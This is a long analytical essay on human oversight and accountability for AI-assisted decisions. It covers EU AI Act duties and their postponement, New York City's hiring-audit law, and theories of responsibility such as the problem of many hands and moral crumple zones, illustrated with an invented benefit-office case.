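Community Notes volunteers can reject an AI system's note only because X lets them. The company can change the rules, and so far it has not had to pay for an independent check of whether the notes are true. Similarly, a benefit office that sets up its own reviews can ignore an expensive or embarrassing finding unless someone outside the office can require it to respond.

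An outside reviewer first needs access to records. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the Robodebt scheme in 2017 and did not call it unlawful. In 2023 a royal commission found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office during that investigation.

A reviewer who has the facts may still be unable to make anyone act on them. In 2017, the Dutch national ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated 232 families unfairly in the childcare benefits affair, and recommended compensation. The government took more than two years to offer it. A duty to respond by a fixed date would have forced the government to explain itself sooner, and a power to stop debt recovery would have protected families in the meantime.

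Reviewers also need independence and money. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. Volunteers like those on Oakland's privacy commission may lack the time to pursue missing documents.

### Institutionalised distrust

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes rules for human oversight that assume overseers will sometimes fail because they lack skill or have the wrong incentives. Laux takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies create trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, fixed terms and courts guard against abuse of power, which makes it safer for citizens to trust officials.

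Laux distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A first-degree overseer, such as a caseworker who disregards a risk score, can affect a decision as it is made. A second-degree overseer, such as an auditor or an appeal panel, can only correct it afterwards. At Meta, the human moderators who decide whether to remove a post are first-degree overseers, and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree one.

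He proposes six principles:

| Principle | What it would involve | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The organisation explains why it uses the system and shows evidence that its overseers can do their job | People may not agree on what counts as a good result |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so that they depend less on one client | New auditors have less experience of the system |
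| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Groups can polarise or amplify their members' errors |
| Limited powers | Separate bodies check one another | Power may move from an expert body to a less expert one |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can appeal or go to court, and overseers may be liable for negligence | People need reasons and explanations before they can use these routes |
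| Transparency | The public learns whether human involvement is real, how well overseers perform and whether they use AI | Publishing information is not enough if laypeople can't understand it |

Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives, but is less sure that they would make overseers more competent. Rotation might even make auditors less competent, so he suggests combining it with a minimum standard of skill.

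The problem with justification is harder to solve. Most people agree that a safety system should prevent deaths, so an organisation can test whether its overseers help prevent them. People agree much less about what makes a benefit decision fair, so a report that scores overseers on protecting fairness may hide a contested choice about what fairness means.

Laux suggests that competition between oversight providers could also keep them in check. But he also warns that auditors may go easy on AI developers to win repeat business. If developers choose their own auditors, competition could reward the most lenient one. Competition would work better if a public body assigned the auditors.

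Testing overseers also costs money. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast *The Human Interface*, Laux describes an organisation that gives an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to say it has instructed her. Someone would have to test her afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked. He would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy this way, but accepts that this is slow and expensive and that businesses may not wait.

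The principles concern people who oversee AI, but most of them would also suit an AI system that checks people. A benefit office, for example, could publish evidence that the software's flags are accurate, use a different supplier from the one that made the risk score, and let caseworkers appeal against the flags. Laux does not extend the principles to such systems. He presents them as a way to improve human control of technology, and says they are no argument for removing that control.

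### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the current text published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, usually the developer, must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the organisation that uses it to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

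These requirements concern what overseers are able to do. A radiologist's software can comply with Article 14 even if she never overrides it, or overrides it mostly when it is right. The article provides for people to review AI outputs but does not require anyone to review those people's decisions.

Article 26 puts duties on deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

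- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that it poses a risk even when used as instructed;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them or to help make those decisions.

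The duty to suspend a system matters most for mutual review, because a problem in one case can lead to action on the whole system. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. But the duty depends on the deployer recognising the risk, and an organisation that relies on the system has a reason to be slow to recognise it.

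The six-month minimum for logs could also be too short. Robodebt recipients had to find payslips several years old, and if a claimant discovers an error after eight months, the office might already have deleted the system's records. The logs cover what the system generates automatically, so an office that wants to examine its caseworkers' judgements has to record their reasons separately.

The strongest outside check in Article 26 applies when police use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect or convicted offender. They need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. If refused, they must stop at once and delete the associated personal data. The requirement does not cover an initial identification based on objective facts directly linked to the offence.

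### Two people for some biometric matches

Article 14 has an additional rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to arrest or deportation.

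The two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator, according to the text of the Act's Recital 73 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Commenting on an earlier draft, Laux argued that two people are too few to improve a decision by pooling their judgements, and that a third would be needed. He is right about overall accuracy, but the rule has a narrower aim. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of true ones, and their errors are independent.

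| Who must confirm a match | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 20% |
| Both of two people | 4% | 36% |
| A majority of three people | 10.4% | 10.4% |

A majority vote among three people wrongly rejects fewer true matches, but requiring two people to agree protects better against acting on a false one. That protection depends on the two making different mistakes. Two colleagues who look at the same blurred image, knowing the software has labelled it a match, may well make the same mistake.

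### What the Act requires about affected groups

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. It applies only to uses listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring system therefore does not have to do this assessment.

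According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe:

1. how the deployer will use the system;
2. for how long and how often;
3. which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including its arrangements for complaints.

The assessment describes the deployer's whole process as well as the software, so it could examine people and the AI system together. For example, a benefit office could ask whether its caseworkers are likely to notice when the address register is out of date. However, deployers carry out the assessment on paper before the system is in use, and it does not review any actual decision.

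The article requires the deployer to identify affected groups, but not to consult them. An office could list "lone parents with irregular incomes" and describe the risks to them without speaking to any of them. Recital 96, which explains the article but is not binding, suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. Amsterdam went further when it presented Smart Check to its Participation Council.

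Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. It gives them no power over the decision and no right to be consulted, though national law may add a right to consultation.

Once the assessment is complete, the deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve them, or even reply, before the system goes into use. The deployer may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, but must update anything out of date. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Spanish consumer organisation, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. It calls for active participation in the assessments and effective ways to oversee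 and enforce them.

### The dates after the Omnibus

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July.

| Article | Annex III systems, such as those for benefits, credit and hiring | AI systems that fall under EU product-safety law |
|---|---|---|
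| 14, human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26, deployers' duties | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 27, impact assessment | 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for deployers. Nobody can yet measure compliance with these articles, because no organisation has to comply with them.

The Omnibus also clarifies the exemption for older systems. If a company lawfully sold at least one copy of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without new obligations unless the design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

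Organisations also no longer have to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems competently. They now only have to take measures to support its development. A separate rule still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

The EU justifies the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Laux also said in the podcast that standards for human oversight were missing and that an international one was far from complete. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis from a network of digital rights groups, argues that the law weakens the AI Act and reopens protections that campaigners had fought hard for. The shortage of standards is a good reason to give organisations more time to test their oversight methods, but a weaker reason to postpone the duty to tell people that a system is helping to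 make decisions about them, since an office could do that in a letter.

### Canada's register and New York City's audits

Canada's federal government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025, with more than 400 entries. Journalists and campaigners can use the register to see which systems exist, and a claimant who finds the right entry may learn that software played a part in her case. But the register provides no review of AI outputs or human decisions. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that describes the register as making systems visible without giving people a way to contest them. Routes to challenge a decision come mainly from a government directive, which the executive can change without a vote in parliament. A bill that would have regulated AI by statute lapsed in January 2025.

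New York City requires something closer to a review. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

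impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. A recruiter then interviews 30 of the selected men and 15 of the selected women, so the ratio across both steps is 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5. An audit of the tool would still report 0.75 because it covers only the tool's selections. An employer could add the second calculation using records it already has.

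The law sets no minimum ratio for a tool, so an employer that publishes a poor result has complied and can keep using the tool, although the result might help a rejected candidate bring a discrimination case. By contrast, California's new law on automated firing forbids an employer to use an output that its reviewer finds inaccurate, but the reviewer can be one of the employer's own staff.

Evidence of compliance in New York is discouraging. In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. In 2025 New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one breach among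 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

### Who can invoke a rule

A law may oblige an agency to do something without giving anyone outside the agency a way to insist on it. Gaikwad and colleagues call this an agency duty, as distinct from an affected-person right, which the person can invoke herself. They propose four questions to ask of any rule on AI:

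- Which people does the rule concern?
- Which harms does it keep track of?
- Where can someone take a complaint?
- Which body has the power to put a mistake right?

A rule that covers only the first two questions helps a government see its own systems, but the answers to the last two determine whether an affected person can do anything about those systems.

The researchers applied this test in North Carolina, where state agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems. They read 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI. The state's framework tells agencies to notify people AI may affect, but also says it creates no enforceable right, so a benefit claimant who never receives a notice can't use the framework to demand one. As of 8 September 2026, the researchers had found no AI-specific right in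 force to challenge or correct a state decision made with AI.

She may still have the ordinary right to appeal. North Carolina lets people who apply for public assistance appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then a court. But if she does not know that AI played a part, she has little reason to question AI's role.

Inventories came first partly because they are easier to create. A governor can order agencies to list their systems, while a right to sue requires legislation and a complaints office needs staff. The strategic roadmap, published in July 2026, gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a date. A way for the public to give feedback is due by December 2026, and disclosure of AI in benefit decisions by March 2027. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and plans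 may win public trust before people have any protection, but have not shown that this has happened.

Executive rules can also disappear quickly. A 2024 memorandum required US federal agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but removed notice and the opt-out. Gaikwad and colleagues consider legislated rights slower to create but more durable. Legislators can still postpone those rights, as the Omnibus shows.

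The table lists who can invoke each instrument discussed here. It includes Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027.

| Instrument | What it reviews | Who can use or enforce it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | AI outputs | Overseers use it; authorities enforce it | One output, or whether the system runs |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Mainly AI outputs | Deployers carry it out; authorities enforce it | Whether a risky system stays in use |
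| AI Act, Article 27 | The planned use of people and AI together | Deployers carry it out; authorities receive the results | The deployer's plans |
| Canada's register | Neither | Anyone can read it | Nothing directly |
| New York City's audit law | AI outputs | Employers commission audits; the city enforces it | Whether an employer may use an unaudited tool |
| North Carolina's notice duty | Neither | State agencies | Nothing that a claimant can demand |
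| Colorado's law | AI-assisted decisions | Consumers can seek correction and human review; only the attorney general enforces it | A single decision |

None of these instruments requires an AI system to check a human decision, or anyone to compare human and AI error rates. People can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the AI Act, but the authority does not have to resolve their individual cases.

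Private rights are not always better than agency duties. A right to sue is most useful to people who can find a lawyer, while a regulator with enough staff can protect those who never complain. Gaikwad and colleagues accept that agency duties can work without private rights, and say their test shows who can act when official oversight fails. Official oversight often seems to fall short. They cite a review that could verify from public records that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have met some of the others without leaving a public record, but an affected person would have had no way of knowing.

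### Courts, ombudsmen and professional regulators

Courts, ombudsmen and professional regulators reviewed human decisions long before AI, and much of their power extends to decisions people make with its help. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. The police argued that an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this review did not satisfy the force's legal duty to consider equality, because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

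Courts can also stop a whole system. In the same year, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to find people at risk of committing welfare fraud. Civil society organisations brought the case, so it did not depend on one claimant's disputed debt. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not transparent enough to check.

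Old legal concepts don't always fit automated systems. In 2018 an Australian federal court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle his debt for a lump sum. The majority held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. If a right of review applies only to "decisions", this reasoning could exclude some automated outputs. Legislators can prevent this by stating that an automated output counts as the agency's decision.

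Ombudsmen can usually investigate how a public agency reached a result, whether or not it used software. They can also look for patterns across many complaints. Their main weaknesses are that they can often only recommend a remedy, and that important records may belong to a private supplier.

Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents about high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. This puts an intermediary between the rights body and the company, but the two bodies must cooperate, and the rights body keeps any power it already had to ask the company directly.

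Professional regulators review people, and their powers don't depend on the tools those people used. In 2025 the High Court in London referred lawyers to their regulators after false case citations appeared in court documents. In one case, the client had used AI to do the research. A medical regulator can likewise ask whether a radiologist had good reason to dismiss a mark that AI software placed on a tumour. It can't order the manufacturer to change the software, which is a matter for the medical device regulator.

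Each of these regulators sees only part of what happened. The radiologist may have dismissed the mark because the software had raised dozens of false alarms that morning, and the software may have passed its tests because nobody tested it with a tired radiologist. A hospital inspector with access to both sets of records could find this out if the hospital had kept the radiologist's first opinion, the software's marks and the final report.

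## Who answers when every party has checked

In an invented case, a warehouse worker who earns £1,300 a month receives an extra £1,100 in March as back pay, because her employer underpaid her the year before. The benefit office's income feed, drawn from payroll records, shows £2,400. Under the benefit rules, back pay does not count as monthly income, but the office stops her housing support anyway. She falls two months behind on her rent before an advice centre gets the decision reversed.

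The error had passed four checks. An AI system scored the claim as almost certainly over the income limit. A caseworker agreed, without opening the payslip that listed the back pay separately. A second AI system audited his decision by comparing the income he had entered with the feed, and the figures matched. A community panel of claimants had approved the whole process in January. When the panel asked about irregular wages, the benefits manager replied that caseworkers would check payslips.

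| | Information available | Power | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score | The total in the feed | Could advise approval or refusal | None, because software has no duties |
| Caseworker | The feed, the score and the payslip, with four minutes for the case | Could approve the claim | Check income against the documents |
| AI audit | The feed and the caseworker's figure | Could flag the decision | None |
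| Community panel | A description of the process, but no cases | Could advise against the process | Raise claimants' concerns |
| Benefits manager | The supplier's manual, which warned that the feed includes one-off payments | Could change the feed, the audit and the time per case | Make sure that the checks worked |

Different parties can cause a harm, answer for it and repair it. The AI score helped cause this one, but the caseworker and the manager have to answer for what they did, because they can deserve blame and software can't. The office has the money and the records, so it should pay the missing support, cover any late fees and look for other claimants with back pay. It can do this within days, before anyone has settled who was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* also separates causing harm from being blameworthy for it, for groups as well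 as individuals.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he explains that blaming only the organisation doesn't solve it, because either all its members are then equally at fault or all are excused. Blaming only individuals can punish people who could not have prevented the harm.

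Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmentation, where people are responsible for different features of it. The benefit case looks more like fragmentation. The caseworker is responsible for the unread payslip and the manager for an audit that could not find the error, but neither is responsible for the unpaid rent as a whole.

Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it, by acting or failing to act, and did not do so in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) rejects some common excuses. The caseworker might say that any colleague with four minutes would have made the same decision. If that excused him, it would excuse every colleague, and nobody would be responsible. The time limit does reduce his share of the blame, because he had few realistic alternatives.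 The manager might say that she could not have foreseen this claimant's back pay, but she is still responsible because she should have known that errors of this kind were likely.

Even so, the individual faults may not account for all of the harm. Thompson therefore wants organisations to name people who will monitor how the work is organised and correct faults in it. If a known fault persists, everyone can see who failed to act. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to assign individual blame. The commission reported that "information was not shared", without identifying whose job reformers needed to redesign.

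### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. But Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, though not yet on this plane. The controls also gave neither pilot any sense of what the other was doing. American news reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots.

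Autopilot certification supports the same conclusion. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. They don't certify the interaction between the two, so when that interaction goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Elish's cases show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often it does. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when a failure becomes public immediately.

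In the benefit office, the caseworker's name is on the refusal letter. The manager could truthfully say that the caseworker had the final decision and that the payslip was in the file. Involving affected people adds another group that could be blamed. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a warning that patients, as well as clinicians, could become scapegoats for failures of medical AI. The office could likewise tell an angry claimant that her own representatives had approved the process.

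### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. They developed the conditions for autonomous weapons but intend them to apply more widely.

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. One example of a failure is software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have classed a husky in the snow as a wolf.

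One can test the benefit office by keeping the £2,400 the same and changing its source. The office should refuse support if all of it was wages, but not if £1,100 of it was back pay. It gave the same answer either way, so it failed the tracking condition. "System" here includes the people, so the same software could be part of a process that passed if caseworkers reliably read payslips.

The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who is in a position to understand two things:

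- what the system can do and what effects it may have;
- that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

At least one person must both understand the system and accept responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept it but overestimate the weapon. In the benefit case, the supplier's engineers knew the feed included one-off payments, while the caseworker knew he was responsible for the decision but trusted the feed.

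The manager therefore met the tracing condition if she had read the warning or could easily have found it. If the supplier had buried it on page 212 of the manual, perhaps nobody met the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users must check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check feasible.

Tracing needs only one responsible person, but mutual review has several, and theory offers less help with dividing responsibility among them. The account in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) would, by its own description, need further work to cover people who share oversight. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) treats overlapping responsibility as a safeguard. It defines "k-oversight" as an arrangement in which at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome, so two-oversight protects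 against one unreliable or rogue agent. Of the benefit office's four apparent checkers, only the caseworker could have caught this error once the claim came in, because the audit had no access to the payslip and the panel never saw the case.

### When each checker relies on the others

The caseworker trusted the feed, the manager trusted the audit, and the panel trusted the caseworkers. Each had some reason to, but as a result none of them read the payslip.

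Hospitals provide some evidence on this problem, because many require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one check and 2.12 with two. If the first nurse was equally careful in both arrangements, the second caught only about 29 per cent of the errors the first had missed.

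Some second checks may exist only on paper. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, participants performed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that a second nurse may verify the details independently or just confirm what a colleague suggested, so a completed form does not prove that two people checked.

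None of this proves that nurses relax because a colleague will also check. Interruptions and heavy workloads could explain hurried checks equally well. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a review which found that most studies comparing one check with two did not establish whether the second was independent. However, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, linked double-checking with lower odds that an error would be harmful. Tennis umpires' error rate on close calls fell slightly, if it changed at all, after Hawk-Eye began to review them, so being checked does not always make people careless.

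Patients and their families also took part in the checking and, according to the same hospital audit, helped detect about one in ten medication errors.

An organisation can make checkers rely less on one another by giving each a separate duty and telling them all what the others do not check. In the benefit office, the caseworker would compare the feed with the payslip, and the audit would include a separate reading of the payslip. The manager would have to tell the panel that nobody had tested the process on irregular wages.

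Recording reasons also helps. If the caseworker has to note which document supports the income figure, a blank entry shows that he did not look. But *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) warns that review can become so burdensome that people do it in name only.

A record that contains only a name could make the crumple zone worse. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes tying every AI classification to the person who authorised its use. It also describes a developer who approves a confident but misleading AI-written security report. To judge that developer fairly, an investigator would need to know how much time she had and what other information she could see.

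### Who reviews the last reviewer

If an auditor checks the AI audit, someone can ask who checks the auditor. Thompson accepts that a hierarchy of overseers has no logical end, and adds that each new layer tends to duplicate the one below, which brings back the problem of many hands.

He suggests two ways around this. One is to place different bodies side by side, with neither in charge of the other. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission proposed a citizens' council to advise alongside government regulators. An earlier federal panel had recommended that such councils have 10 to 20 members, including people directly affected, with officials attending but not voting.

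The other option is to have the higher body choose who does the checking. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the US Senate adopted a proposal for a board that would assign a credit rating agency to each new asset-backed bond issue. The board would have chosen agencies by their competence and performance, without redoing their ratings. Congress dropped the proposal from the final law, so it remains untested.

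Random re-review costs less than adding another permanent layer of review. Suppose the benefit office re-examines a random 2 per cent of decisions from the original documents. If the same error affects 150 claimants with back pay, the chance of drawing at least one of them is about 95 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a mistake that affects only one person. Re-review is therefore a good way to find faults in a process, but claimants still need a right of appeal. Re-review would also have missed the back pay if reviewers had compared the decision with the same feed instead of the original documents.

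Laux's proposal to rotate auditors would also suit these reviewers, but it could cut them off from inside information. Thompson notes that overseers often learn about an organisation's problems from colleagues who have become friends. An office could rotate only some of its reviewers each year so it doesn't lose all of this knowledge at once.

### When a panel's approval becomes a shield

An organisation can use a reviewer's approval to deflect criticism. Thompson's account of credit rating agencies gives a well-documented example. Before the crisis, banks used high ratings to persuade investors securities were safe. The banks also paid for the ratings, and this business supplied nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. Some of the agencies' analysts knew the securities were almost worthless.

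A community panel earns far less from its approval, but it may still depend on the office for its fees, information and existence. Even so, panels don't always approve. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to abandon Smart Check, but the city tested it anyway.

The best protection is to keep liability with the organisation that uses the system. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that a reviewer's approval does not transfer the deployer's accountability. In the benefit case, the office would owe the claimant the same compensation whether or not the panel had approved. The panel would answer only for its own work, for example if it had ignored complaints about back pay.

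This could be hard on an office whose supplier hid a fault, but the office can recover its costs from the supplier under their contract. The claimant has no contract with the supplier and should not have to work out which of five parties to pursue.

### Who should have the final say

Kandikatla and Radeljić use the term "human-in-command" for arrangements in which people keep ultimate authority over an AI system, even when it acts autonomously. The strongest reason to always leave the final decision to a person is that a person can explain and answer for it. But legal authority can exceed real control. American regulations make the pilot in command the "final authority" on operating an aircraft, and Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld this, although software controls most of a typical flight. Kandikatla and Radeljić would let people monitor low-risk systems and intervene when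 something goes wrong, rather than approve everything.

Another position gives the final say to whichever party is measurably better at the task. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how pilots defer by default to collision-avoidance systems in split-second emergencies but can override them. On Airbus planes, the computers normally overrule any dangerous move by the pilot, but control passes to the pilot under certain conditions, such as a missing sensor reading. Flight 447 shows the risk of this arrangement, because two relatively inexperienced pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose instruments they did not understand.

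A benefit office would also struggle to tell whether its staff or its AI system judges claims better. It rarely learns which of its refusals were wrong, and a system that is more accurate on average may be worse for people with back pay.

The final say can also depend on the kind of question. The most accurate party, human or AI, would settle questions of fact, such as the amount on a payslip. Legislators, courts and affected groups would settle questions of value, such as how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one overpayment. This way, being accurate about facts would not entitle a party to decide what is fair.

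What looks like a fact can depend on a value judgement. Legislators had to decide whether "monthly income" includes back pay, even though the term sounds like something software can look up. The engineers who built the feed made the opposite choice, probably without realising they were making one.

Dividing authority by question is still the most convincing of these positions, as long as someone is responsible for the definitions that turn rules into data. In the benefit office, the manager would have to approve the definition of income, test it on real payslips with the panel's help, and switch the software off if it failed.
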